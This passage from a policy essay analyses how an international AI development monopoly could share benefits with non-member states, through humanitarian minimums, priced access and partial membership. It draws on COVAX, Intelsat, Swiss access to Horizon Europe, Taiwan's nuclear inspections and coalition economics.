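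Resolution 2664 permits aid but does not require anyone to give it. Under ordinary sanctions, permission can be enough, because if one donor refuses, another may step in. But if a sole developer is the only producer of a drug and refuses to supply it, no one else can, so permission is not enough unless the developer also has a duty to supply.

### Vaccines: who waits

COVAX was an attempt to create such a supply. WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, set it up in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world, with donors paying for 92 poorer economies. They aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but COVAX did not ship its billionth until January 2022. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 economies.

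COVAX came close to its target, but two years late, and in a pandemic the delay was most of the problem. It had money but no first claim on any factory's output. Rich governments had signed their own contracts with manufacturers and were ahead in the queue. India, home of COVAX's main early supplier, restricted exports in 2021 when its own cases surged.

COVAX also reserved up to 5 per cent of its doses for people whom no government would reach, such as refugees and residents of areas under rebel control. Very little of this reserve was delivered, partly because manufacturers wanted someone to accept legal liability for side effects, as governments normally do. A minimum that bypasses an outside government would raise the same problem, and the regime would probably have to accept the liability itself.

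Governments tried to fix the supply problem in the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. Participating manufacturers would sign contracts with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, they would aim to make 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce available to WHO as they produce them. They would donate at least 10 per cent of production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for WHO at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the supplies according to health risk and need. The agreement thus combines a humanitarian minimum with priced access, and it sets the minimum as a share of output so that the poor do not have to wait for a surplus.

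None of this is in force. Governments cannot sign the agreement until they adopt an annex, still unfinished, on how countries will share pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* describes the deadlock after the seventh round of talks. Developed countries wanted users to be able to obtain genetic sequences anonymously. Nobody could then trace which company had used which data, so developing countries would have to hand over theirs with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that after a ninth round in November 2026, governments said they would finish the annex in time for the May 2027 World Health Assembly.

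The dispute shows that outside states may have something to bargain with. A sole developer trying to spot new diseases early would need samples and sequences from countries that had not joined. African governments have proposed that this material stay with the countries or regions that collect it. Under their proposal, a manufacturer would have to accept the collectors' terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using the data. Pakistan told the November meeting that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back", as Cullinan reports.

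At the same meeting, Indonesia said that no country wants its response to the next pandemic to depend on charity. This is close to the objection that a humanitarian minimum becomes an excuse for giving no more. A regime could send some vaccines and flood warnings, then decide it owes outside states nothing else. Past experience gives the objection some support. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) notes that benefit-sharing in health has tended to fall short of advancing equity, and that many countries remain left behind in space technology despite the UN's call for space to benefit everyone. Rich governments also funded COVAX while outbidding it for vaccines.

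Still, scrapping the minimum would not make members any more generous, and it would deprive the people who need it most. The better remedy is to word the minimum so that members cannot easily use it as an excuse to give no more. It can be a fixed share of output, as in the Pandemic Agreement. The treaty can also bar members from counting humanitarian supplies towards any other promise, and require them to review the list every few years as AI makes new things possible. None of this forces members to exceed the minimum, so the objection still partly holds. A larger minimum would also leave recipients dependent on the giver, although the continuity clauses and binding access rights in ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from a European think tank, would make supply harder to cut off.

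### The Oxford framework

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), by researchers connected with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and access to them, "under conditions of safety". The framework tries to combine generosity with caution through three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The researchers wrote it for a world of competing companies and governments, but a sole developer would face the same choices.

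The Oxford definition is unusual because it includes non-proliferation, so spreading the means to build a biological weapon would not count as sharing a benefit. In most arguments about outside states, one side wants to share, the other wants to keep things safe, and every benefit is a concession by the side that wants safety. Outside states also have an interest in non-proliferation, since their own people could be the victims of such a weapon.

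The definition only moves the conflict to the middle pillar. Training engineers is the surest way for a country to stop needing help, but those engineers could also staff the country's own AI programme. The regime could teach a hospital's technicians to maintain a diagnostic system without teaching them to train large models. Keeping the two kinds of training separate would become harder the more independent a country wanted to be.

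A September 2025 workshop at the Oxford Martin School produced more specific mechanisms, several of which could serve a humanitarian minimum. One is a patent pool, in which patent owners license their patents together on agreed terms. Such pools have helped get life-saving medicines to more people, and one for AI-discovered drugs would let factories in outside states make their own doses. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also recommends shared public infrastructure, including data in many languages and models that need little computing power. It further recommends reviewing the harms and benefits of AI after its release in poorer countries, which would give outside states evidence about which tools help their patients.

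Adan and colleagues also set out conditions that states would need to meet to be ready to receive these benefits. Some such conditions are practical, such as having refrigerators for vaccines that must be kept cold. But a regime might also call a country ready only when it had accepted inspectors or a limit on AI training. Patients' access would then depend again on what their government was willing to sign.

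## Priced access and partial membership: the case for selling to outside states

A humanitarian minimum leaves out most of what an outside state might want from advanced AI, such as software for its tax office or computing time for its engineers. Under priced access, the regime would sell these things. Members would give up some of the pressure of a ban but gain money, information and a more flexible way to reward membership.

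### What the regime would gain

AI is expensive to develop but comparatively cheap to supply to one more customer. Once members have paid to train a model, almost any sale above the cost of running it helps to recover that investment. The proceeds could also pay for the humanitarian minimum.

Selling remote access would also keep outside customers on machines the regime can monitor. If the regime refused to sell, those customers might turn to smuggled chips or an old downloaded model, which nobody could monitor. But a government with something to hide will keep its sensitive work off the regime's machines, so the regime would probably learn mainly about the customers it has the least reason to worry about.

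A price is also easier to adjust than a ban. Members could charge outside states 10 per cent more than members pay, see whether anyone joins, and then change the figure. An outside government could work out what it would save by joining. A modest surcharge would leave smugglers a much smaller margin than a ban would.

The revenue could itself become a problem. A regime that drew much of its budget from outside customers would hesitate to cut off a rich one for breaking the rules, and might not want that customer to join and start paying the members' lower rate.

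### Money, conditions and inspection

The regime could charge money, set conditions on use, or require access for its inspectors. The burden of a money price depends mostly on the buyer's wealth.

Conditions on use restrict what the buyer may do with its purchase. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought takes as its model, could provide specialised services only for non-military purposes. A seller can enforce such a rule fairly well on a system it runs itself, but hardly at all on chips it has shipped abroad.

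Other conditions cover how the buyer uses its own equipment. Under Forethought's draft, the regime pays states in good standing for keeping to its training limit. The project would reserve 10 per cent of its equity for these countries, dividing half equally and half by population. If 150 countries qualified, the equal half would give each a thirtieth of one per cent of the equity. On annual profits of $300 billion, that would come to $100 million, which would matter a great deal to a small island state but little to a large economy.

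To check a promise about a state's own computers, the regime needs inspectors or some technical substitute. Inspection may cost the buyer little money, but it can expose military and commercial secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to chips. MIRI hopes that tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips would later allow more uses with fewer inspections.

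Conditions and inspection are meant to make members safer, so a regime that accepts payment instead has to decide how much safety it is willing to give up for the money.

### How a sole seller would set prices

Competition normally stops a company from charging far above its costs. A ban on rival development would remove that limit, so the sole developer's prices would depend largely on what its members wanted the prices to achieve.

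Suppose it costs the developer $10 million to supply one state with a model for a year. A poor outside state would pay up to $15 million, and a rich one up to $200 million.

| Pricing rule | Poor state | Rich state | Left for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At cost | Pays $10 million | Pays $10 million | Nothing |
| One price, set to earn the most | Goes without | Pays $200 million | $190 million |
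| What each buyer can pay | Pays $15 million | Pays $200 million | $195 million |
| Cost plus a 60 per cent surcharge | Goes without | Pays $16 million | $6 million |

Selling at cost is the most generous rule, but "cost" is ambiguous. If it covers only the electricity and computers that run the model, outside states benefit from training that only members paid for. If it also includes a share of the training bill, the price could be several times higher and some poor states would drop out.

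Charging each buyer as much as it can pay would raise the most money and still give poor states access. But poor states would gain almost nothing, since they would pay nearly everything the service was worth to them. Governments would also have a reason to understate their means. A published formula based on national income per head would be less precise but harder to manipulate, and it could leave each buyer with some of the gain.

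The surcharge for staying outside has the most perverse result, because it drives away poor states, which may be outside only because they could not afford to join, and barely affects rich ones. Members could partly avoid this by scaling the surcharge to income, or by waiving it for states that want to join but cannot meet the entry conditions.

Resale limits all of these schemes except selling to everyone at cost. If members pay $10 million and one of them resells the service for $13 million, no outside state will pay $16 million. Customers can resell too. A poor state with a $15 million contract could sell its allowance for $50 million to a rich state that would otherwise pay more, and both would be better off at the developer's expense. A surcharge therefore can't exceed the cost and risk of buying through a reseller.

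The developer could cap each customer's use and ask who the users were. This would catch a member that openly resold its allowance, but not necessarily a company that built the model into a product. Accounting software that uses the model is an ordinary export and a rebranded chatbot is resale, but many products would fall in between. The regime would also need member governments to police their own exporters, who would profit from the trade.

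### Intelsat: the same rate for everyone

Intelsat sold satellite capacity to states outside the organisation without a surcharge. Its founding treaty, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), gave every applicant the same rate for a given type of service.

Intelsat's members contributed capital broadly in proportion to their use of the satellites and got it back with compensation, usually at least 14 per cent, according to Wear (1995) in *INTELSAT*. Wear, who was Intelsat's general counsel, wrote that a non-member government could nominate a telecommunications company to use the satellites, but the company could not invest. Intelsat then had 136 signatories and served more than 200 countries, territories and dependencies.

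Resale could not reduce this advantage, because the owners earned their return no matter who used the capacity. The advantage was worth less than 14 per cent, since members could have invested the money elsewhere. A sole developer could copy the arrangement by charging everyone the same price and paying dividends only to members, but a poor member with little to invest would then gain little by joining.

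Charging the same wholesale rate did not guarantee a fair price for the public. Intelsat mostly sold to national telecommunications companies, often monopolies, which resold the service. According to *INTELSAT*, a chapter by Pelton, an Intelsat executive, its charges typically made up 8 per cent or less of what the final customer paid for a complete international circuit. The rest covered ground stations, national networks and profit. At that share, a 50 per cent surcharge by Intelsat would have added only about 4 per cent to the customer's bill. To get cheap access to schools and small businesses, an AI regime would have to monitor its resellers' prices.

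The Soviet Union was one of Intelsat's outside users. *Soviet Space Cooperation*, drawn from a 1989 report for a US Senate committee, describes it as a "non-owner user" that sent observers to Intelsat's meetings. The Los Angeles Times' *The Soviets will not join Intelsat at the present* (1985) reported that it could join at any time. That year it signed a memorandum on the rights it already had as an outside user. Commentators expected it to join later, but by 1989 it had not.

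According to a declassified CIA analysis, the Soviet Union refused to join Intelsat because it thought the United States had too much power there, but it did not see this as a bar to practical cooperation. The Soviet Union also led a rival network, Intersputnik. Intelsat's members had to consult the organisation before using separate satellites for international public traffic, partly to protect it from serious economic harm. Outside states paid the same rate as members but had no such duty.

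Equal access thus let the Soviet Union use the satellites without dropping its political objection. This did Intelsat little harm, because a state that stayed outside did not make the satellites dangerous. A sole AI developer would have more reason to worry about an outside state that was building its own advanced models.

Intelsat's pricing also depended on limited competition. It could not charge more on busy routes or give large customers a discount, and it served small and poor countries on thinly used routes that its competitors avoided. By 1995 cables and private satellites were competing for the profitable traffic. A restructuring in 2001 created a private company, Intelsat, Ltd., and left an intergovernmental organisation that now has 149 member states (ITSO, 2026). A sole AI developer could keep using profits from rich customers to serve poor ones as long as its ban on rivals held.

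### Switzerland's exclusion from Horizon Europe

The European Union offers partial membership of Horizon Europe, its €95 billion research programme for 2021 to 2027. An "associated" country pays into the budget, and its researchers can then take part on equivalent terms to EU researchers. The European Commission's *List of Participating Countries in Horizon Europe* (2026) notes that the EU can still restrict particular projects to protect its strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security.

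Switzerland had been associated with the previous programme, but talks on a wider agreement with the EU broke down in May 2021 and left it outside the new one. Switzerland said it was ready to negotiate association immediately. Swissinfo reported that the EU wanted concrete steps towards resuming the wider talks, so Switzerland's willingness to pay was not enough.

Swiss researchers could still join about two-thirds of the Horizon Europe research programme if their government paid, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Implementation of the Swiss transitional measures for Horizon Europe*. The part closed to them included the European Research Council's (ERC) prestigious individual grants. Swissinfo's *Horizon Europe* reported that 28 researchers at Swiss universities had won ERC grants but would have to move to an eligible country to use them.

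The Swiss government made CHF 2.6 billion available to replace EU funding for 2021 to 2024. Swiss researchers would have received a similar amount if Switzerland had been associated with the EU's research programmes, according to *Transitional measures 2021–2024 for the Horizon package*, from the Swiss state secretariat for research (SERI). Exclusion may therefore have cost Switzerland fairly little money, but its scientists lost the chance to lead the most prominent European projects and to compete for the best-known grants.

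Swiss universities warned that top researchers would leave or stop coming. When Swissinfo followed up on the replacement grants, only one winner had left to keep an ERC Starting Grant. That early count left out people who had decided not to move to Switzerland, and more than half of the country's researchers come from abroad.

The EU lost the Swiss contribution and some of the work of a very active partner. Switzerland says it was the most active associated country in the 2014–2020 programme.

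Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating a broad package in December 2024, and Swiss researchers regained access to almost all calls for proposals from January 2025. Switzerland initially budgeted CHF 666 million for that year, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland budgets CHF 666m to rejoin EU research programmes*. That is more than CHF 70 per resident. Swissinfo also reported that Swiss researchers won 80 ERC grants, worth about €160 million, in the first year back. The Swiss payment also covered other grants and programmes, so these figures do not show whether the country got back more than it paid.

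In March 2026 the Swiss government asked for another CHF 67.3 million, citing a bigger EU research budget, exchange rates and a reserve in case its share went up. Parliament approved CHF 58.3 million. The Swiss People's Party objected that the EU was taking advantage of Switzerland by increasing the programmes' budgets, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament grants millions for EU research projects*. Other parties dismissed the complaint, but Switzerland has less control over the price than EU members do. It takes part in the programme committees but has no vote in the EU institutions that set the budget.

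Under the wider package, Switzerland would also have to adopt some European laws, which Bloomberg's *Swiss Government Pushes EU Deal as a ‘Strategic Necessity’* (2026) describes as a major point of contention, and contribute to the EU's spending on economic and social cohesion. Libnanews' *EU–Switzerland* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the package in November 2026, but Switzerland had not finished its own approval procedure. The research agreement already applied provisionally, so the EU has opened its programmes before receiving everything it bargained for. It may have to decide whether to close them again if Swiss voters reject the rest.

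Switzerland was in a strong position for an outsider because it had money, universities and the freedom to replace what it had lost. The regime would forbid a state outside an AI monopoly to build its own advanced models, so that state could replace much less and would be in a weaker position if the price rose.

### Taiwan's nuclear inspections

Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) without being a member. As the Republic of China, it signed and ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1971 the People's Republic took over China's seat at the United Nations, and the IAEA stopped recognising Taiwan's government as China's representative. Most governments no longer treat Taiwan as a party to the treaty. IAEA inspectors have kept visiting its nuclear facilities under a December 1971 agreement between the agency, Taiwan and the United States.

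In return, Taiwan could buy American reactors, equipment and fuel. Under a newer cooperation agreement with the United States, in force since 2014, it also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, both of which can produce material for bombs. Taiwan admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency but has no vote there.

The inspections did not stop Taiwan from working secretly towards a nuclear weapon in the 1970s and 1980s. American pressure ended the work, and in 1988 Taiwan shut down a research reactor that could have produced plutonium. Taiwan depended on the United States for its security as well as for nuclear fuel, so Washington had far more influence than an ordinary supplier.

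The arrangement supports MIRI's suggestion that Taiwan could admit AI inspectors without signing the treaty. It gives less reason for confidence about states that do not rely on a member for their defence. A regime that sold chips to such a state in exchange for inspections would need another way to respond to any violation the inspectors found.

### Combining free, paid and members-only benefits

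A regime could combine several sets of terms instead of choosing one for every benefit. One possible division looks like this:

| Layer | Who could have it | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Free minimum | Everyone | Basic humanitarian goods, such as vaccines and flood warnings |
| Paid services | Outside states that accept conditions on use | API access to tested models, ordinary AI-made products and a limited amount of monitored computing |
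| Inspected access | Outside states that also limit their own training and admit inspectors | Stronger models, more remote computing and small numbers of chips in declared facilities |
| Members-only core | Members | Votes, ownership, bulk chip shipments, chip-making equipment and details of training methods |

Prices in the paid layers could depend on national income, and the profits could help fund the free minimum. Access subject to inspection is a form of partial membership. Some members might not receive everything in the core either, as with chip-making equipment under MIRI's draft.

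The EU divides its research programmes in a similar way. Switzerland gained access to Horizon Europe's strategic calls, including those on AI and quantum technology, only after the European Commission completed a validation process in December 2025 (SERI, *Status update*, 2025). Some calls remained open only to EU states and the other members of the European Economic Area (EEA), Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The terms announced in December 2024 for the separate Digital Europe Programme reserved cybersecurity and semiconductors for EU states and, to a limited extent, the other EEA countries. The members of an AI regime would probably want to protect much the same subjects.

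Members would be tempted to put harmless but valuable services in the core to make joining more attractive. They could limit this by requiring a published safety reason for keeping anything other than votes and ownership there. They would also have to review the layers regularly. A model too risky to offer widely one year may be ordinary two years later, and an old model may become more dangerous if someone finds a new way to misuse it.

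### Could a rich state buy its way out?

A rich outside state might pay the surcharge every year, refuse inspectors and keep training its own models. Suppose it buys services that would cost a member $2 billion a year, so a 50 per cent surcharge adds $1 billion. If the state values its own programme at $20 billion a year and would have to close it to join, it will pay the surcharge and stay out. The regime would need a surcharge of more than 1,000 per cent to change that decision through price alone. Few other customers could afford that rate, and resellers would quickly undercut it.

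A small state with no AI programme gives up much less by joining than a state that has one, so even a modest surcharge on outsiders might persuade it. Surcharges therefore work best on the states whose absence matters least to safety.

The obvious remedy is to set some duties that states cannot pay to avoid. Any state that wanted stronger models or chips would have to limit its training and admit inspectors, however much it offered to pay. Switzerland's experience gives this some support. It was rich and willing to contribute, but it stayed outside the EU's research programme for years while the EU insisted on a wider settlement. But the EU was refusing research grants to a friendly neighbour, and it lost little by doing so. Members might make exceptions for a much larger customer or a strategic partner, as nuclear suppliers did when they gave India a waiver in 2008.

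The remedy also leaves open who should be able to buy ordinary paid services. Forethought proposes selling even restricted API access only to states that keep to the training limit, so a rich state with its own advanced programme could not buy it. That closes the loophole but gives up the monitored contact that was one of the reasons for selling. If members sold such a state basic services anyway, they could still see some of what it was doing and would have some ability to cut off its access, but the state would keep its programme. Selling seems defensible for low-risk systems such as translation software, but much less so for a model that can write code for a rival laboratory.

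## Does withholding benefits bring states in?

The only argument that could justify withholding every benefit, including medicines, from states outside the monopoly is that doing so would pressure them to join. This works only if governments would join to get those benefits, which depends on what they would give up by joining.

### When joining pays

A government that joins gets the members' benefits. In return it accepts inspectors, restricts its companies and perhaps swallows a political objection like the one that kept the Soviet Union out of Intelsat. It also closes its own programme to develop advanced AI. If it stays out, it keeps the programme and takes whatever the regime gives or sells to outside states. It will join if:

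member benefits − cost of joining ≥ outside benefits + value of own programme

The access gap is member benefits minus outside benefits, so the condition can also take this form:

access gap ≥ cost of joining + value of own programme

A small state enjoys the regime's general improvement in safety whether or not it joins, so that improvement drops out of the comparison.

Suppose member benefits are worth 10 to every state and the drawbacks of joining amount to 3. Membership is then worth a net 7, and a state will join if staying out is worth 7 or less.

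| State | Value of own programme | Joins if outside access is worth |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 7 or less |
| Modest programme | 4 | 3 or less |
| Advanced programme | 9 | Stays out even at 0 |

The state with no programme would join even if outsiders received more than half of what members do. The regime could therefore offer a generous humanitarian minimum without losing states like this as members. A new vaccine given to everyone wouldn't narrow the gap between members and outsiders, since both would gain the same amount. The gap narrows only when the regime gives outsiders something it had reserved for members.

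Exclusion fails with the advanced state because outside access can't fall below zero. That state gets 7 by joining and 9 by staying out, so the regime has to find another 2. It could improve the members' package, cut the cost of joining from 3 to 1, or make the programme less valuable, for example by denying it chips. (The condition treats the programme's value as fixed, although access to the regime's models might make a programme either less necessary or easier to run.)

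The state might also gain the missing 2 from being safer. If its programme is dangerous, joining would make the world safer, including for itself, so the safety benefit would no longer cancel out when it compares joining with staying out. Persuading its government that the danger is real could then lead it to join, although exclusion could not.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models a version of this choice in which two rival powers could limit AI together, using devices built into chips to verify or enforce the limits. An equal agreement is worth 1 to each power. Winning an unrestricted race is worth 1.5, and losing it, or a catastrophe that ruins both, is worth 0. If the race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a power should prefer the agreement unless its chance of winning, if no catastrophe occurs, exceeds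 about 74 per cent.

A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would therefore stay out, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08. If the risk of catastrophe were 20 per cent, racing would be worth only 0.96 and the leader would join. Aarne and Petrie add that the weaker power could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader.

The result depends heavily on how much a government values winning. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 56 per cent chance of winning would be enough to make racing attractive at the original level of risk. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic and could make racing look less attractive than it is. Still, the model helps explain why withholding benefits has so little influence on a leading state, since a government that expects to win the race expects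 to have those benefits anyway.

### Changing the price

The regime could also sell services to outside states. In an example with the same three states, every outsider gets a free minimum worth 2 and can buy services worth another 6, before subtracting the price.

| Price of the services | Value of outside access | No programme | Modest programme | Advanced programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
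| 1 | 7 | Joins | Stays out and buys | Stays out and buys |
| 5 | 3 | Joins | Joins | Stays out and buys |
| More than 6, or no sale | 2 | Joins | Joins | Stays out without buying |

Charging a price of 5 for access brings in as many of these states as a ban does. But at that price, the only state still buying access is the one with the advanced programme, and that is the state members have the most reason to worry about supplying.

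The regime could charge each outside state according to the size of its AI programme. States with the most valuable programmes would then pay the most, but governments would also benefit from hiding what they were doing.

### Why large coalitions fall apart

Economists have long studied a harder version of the problem, in which nobody can withhold the treaty's benefits. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, started from the fact that no third party can enforce such a treaty. He found in both of his models that when many countries share a resource, an agreement improves little on what they would do without one.

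Barrett (1998) explains in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that a treaty has to suit each country individually, because none can be forced to sign. It also has to suit the members as a group, because they can always renegotiate. If one country drops out, the others must want to carry out the punishment they threatened.

An example with invented numbers shows how this limits the size of a treaty. Suppose each country that makes the effort loses 3.5 by doing so and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If there are four countries and all make the effort, each gains 4 − 3.5, or 0.5. If one stopped, the other three would each lose 0.5 by carrying on, so they would stop too. The first country would then lose its own gain, and because it can foresee this, it stays in.

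With ten countries, each gains 6.5 when all take part. If one drops out, the other nine still gain 5.5 each by carrying on, so they do. The country that left gets 9 without contributing. Members could threaten to abandon the treaty if a country leaves, but nobody would believe them.

Countries can credibly threaten to abandon cooperation only when they have little to lose by doing so. Barrett concludes that such threats can sustain full cooperation among all of the world's 200 or so countries only when the total gains from it are small. For some problems, they can't sustain full cooperation among even three countries.

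He also finds that a treaty that can stop countries from leaving can usually stop them from cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. It would be dangerous to assume this about AI, because a secret training run might go unnoticed for months, and a member that cheated could use the chips and knowledge it had received as a member. An AI regime would therefore need inspections even if no member wanted to leave.

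The theory applies most directly to an AI treaty that offers safety and little else. Under such a treaty, a state with a lot to give up would prefer others to make the sacrifice. To attract that state, the regime needs a benefit it can withhold from outsiders. Barrett notes that the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with non-parties, whereas the Kyoto climate agreement had no comparable deterrent.

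### Climate clubs

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, worked out how large the penalty for staying out would have to be to bring states into a climate agreement. Members of his club would set a minimum price per ton of carbon dioxide emitted, through a tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

He divided the world into 15 regions, each of which would join only if joining made it better off. A computer program then searched for stable memberships, which no region or group of regions would gain by changing. It tried four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

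| Carbon price per ton | Regions that join with no tariff | Regions that join with a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | None | All 15 from about 2 per cent |
| $25 | None | Nine at 1 per cent; all 15 from about 2 per cent |
| $50 | None | About three at 2 per cent; 13 at 6 per cent |
| $100 | None | About four at 9 per cent; still not all at 10 per cent |

(The figures of about three and about four are averages, because in those cases the membership kept changing.)

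A modest tariff on non-members is enough to fill a climate club that has a low carbon price. Raising the carbon price makes membership much more expensive but leaves the tariff unchanged, so regions start to leave. Fewer countries then impose the tariff, which weakens the penalty for being outside the club. At a carbon price of $100 a ton, clubs with mid-range tariffs cut emissions less than they would at $50.

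The regions with the most to give up were the least likely to join. South Africa, whose economy was very carbon-intensive, joined in 45 per cent of the cases with a tariff, while the European Union joined in 83 per cent. A state that closes an advanced AI programme probably gives up an amount closer to what the $100 club required than to what the $25 club did.

In Nordhaus's example, the carbon price is $25 and every rich country except the United States has joined the club. Joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4 per cent tariff.

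That is a swing of $52.3 billion. The tariff would cost the United States $15.6 billion if it stayed out, and the other $36.7 billion is what it would gain as a member by imposing tariffs on countries still outside. So in this example, most of the incentive to join comes from being able to penalize others.

### Which assumptions fail for AI

Members of the climate club earn money by penalising outsiders with a tariff, whereas members of an AI regime lose money by refusing to sell to them. A surcharge on AI sales is therefore more like the tariff than a ban is, since it hurts the outside state and raises money for members. But the surcharge can't be set as high as a tariff, because an outside state that thinks the price is too high can stop buying more easily than it can stop exporting.

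Nordhaus also assumes that outside states don't retaliate, because countries would first change trade law to forbid it. According to a summary of *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions*, sanctions can enlarge a coalition that is already large, but retaliation can destabilise a small one. An outside state might respond to an AI ban by withholding minerals, parts for chip factories or samples of a new virus. Such retaliation would be hardest to withstand in the early years of a regime with few members.

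Climate damage adds up gradually in the model, so a club with 13 of the 15 regions is a success. An AI regime with the same membership might fail if one of the two missing regions could build a catastrophic system. Nordhaus acknowledges that a catastrophic threshold for damage would change his results, since many different combinations of countries could keep the world just below it. Each country would then have a reason to hope that others make the effort.

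His countries already trade with one another and know roughly what a tariff would cost them. A sole developer's best benefits would not yet exist when governments had to decide whether to join. In the illustration, member benefits were worth 10, but a cautious finance ministry might count them as 5 until it had seen some of them.

Nordhaus rules out payments between members as well, because a dispute over shares can break up a coalition. Suppose three countries split a joint gain of 300 equally, but a majority can change the split. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and the bargaining can continue without end. A regime meant to share the benefits of AI has to decide how to divide them. It could fix the shares by a formula that is hard to amend, but then it would have less to offer a state that wanted special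 terms.

A small climate club has little trade to threaten, but a small group of countries can withhold most of the world's advanced chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) estimates that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. An AI regime that included them could have considerable leverage from the start, at least until other countries built an alternative.

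### Sharing benefits to pay for restraint

O'Keefe would use this leverage to reward members as well as to restrict outsiders. Under his plan, members would regulate the most capable AI systems, share the benefits of safe ones and prevent non-members from obtaining dangerous ones. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and the restrictions would stop non-members from undercutting them. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced AI hardware and software.

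The countries that gained most from AI would have to contribute, and recipients could choose among several kinds of support, including cheaper access to models, computing power reserved for running them, help adapting them to local needs, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to take the lead in saying what would attract them. He is trying to raise the value of membership rather than only lower the value of staying out.

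The plan assumes that private companies will do most advanced development and that governments will regulate them. Regulation would place little burden on a country with no such companies, so a modest package of benefits could make up for it. A sole developer would require more of a country that had its own laboratories, because they would have to close, not just meet safety standards. Compensation that was enough for regulation might fall far short for closure.

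Money may not be enough for such a state. If it has to give up a source of military and economic power, it may want power in return, such as a veto over dangerous uses of the new system or a guarantee of its own security. A rival might find the American veto in Forethought's draft hard to accept, however large its own dividend.

States also have to believe the promise of benefits. Suppose a state thinks it has only a 60 per cent chance of receiving benefits worth 10, while the cost of joining, 3, is certain. It will value membership at 6 − 3, or 3. If its own programme is worth 4, it will stay out even if non-members receive no benefits. If it fully trusted the regime, it would value membership at 7 and join. A better reputation for delivering benefits could therefore bring in more members than a stricter ban on sharing them with non-members.

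The doubt is worse if the sole developer succeeds. A body with a decisive lead in AI could break its promises, and states that had dismantled their own programmes would have little to threaten it with. A cautious state might agree to suspend its programme first and dismantle it only as the benefits arrived. Members would worry that the states receiving benefits might break their promises. O'Keefe warns that a poorly designed scheme could let a recipient defect and keep the chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

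He also expects competition from Chinese offers of technology with fewer conditions. If an outside state could get help worth 4 elsewhere, the regime could not reduce the value of staying out below 4, whatever it withheld. In the original example, the state with the modest programme would then refuse to join. A working monopoly would forbid rivals from developing new advanced models but might not stop them from supplying older ones, which could be good enough for many governments.

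### Members may prefer to sell

Once a state has refused to join, the threat to withhold benefits has failed, and members have to decide whether to carry it out. If a state with an advanced AI programme will stay out regardless, members who refuse to sell to it lose the income without getting it to join. They might still refuse for safety, or to show other governments that they carry out their threats. But the second reason is weaker when the customer is rich and there are few other governments left to persuade.

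Eichner and Pethig (2015) found a similar problem when they modelled a trade embargo against countries that stayed out of a global environmental agreement. The embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how much the countries differed and on other conditions. In some cases it would have held together an agreement that otherwise collapsed, but the threat to impose it was not credible. Payments between members sometimes made that threat credible. This complicates Nordhaus's warning about payments. They may strengthen a coalition if members can settle them in advance, but break it up if members keep bargaining over them.

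A single member is more tempted to sell to outside states than the group is. A country that makes chips bears most of the cost of refusing a sale, but every member shares whatever leverage the refusal creates. If it sells secretly, it keeps the profit while the others lose leverage. Having only one developer makes secret sales of remote access to advanced models easier to police, because there is only one seller to watch. It doesn't help with chips if several countries still make parts of them, or with members that resell what they buy.

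A regime could compensate the members that lose the most business. It could also make refusal the default, as Trager and colleagues suggested for import bans. A surcharge requires less self-control from members than a ban because they receive the revenue, although individual members could still undercut it. For low-risk services, that is a good reason to prefer a surcharge.

### Waiting for a better offer

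A state that wants to join may still wait, hoping the regime will improve its terms. Suppose outside access is worth 5 a year to a state with no programme, and membership is worth 7 after costs. The state would gain 2 a year by joining now. But if it expects holding out for one year to get it an extra 3 in every later year, waiting is the better choice. If many states think this way, the regime starts with few members, and those that joined early may regret not waiting.

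Some states would wait to see whether the regime keeps its promises, which is a better reason for delay. Members could shorten that wait by delivering something useful early, such as the cancer treatment hoped for in the MAGIC proposal.

The regime could also reserve extra shares for states that join by a certain date. This would discourage bargaining, but it would punish governments that are late because they are poor or in a civil war. Nordhaus's scheme would exempt the poorest countries from a member's duties until they reached a middle level of income. An AI regime could similarly keep the early terms open for such countries.

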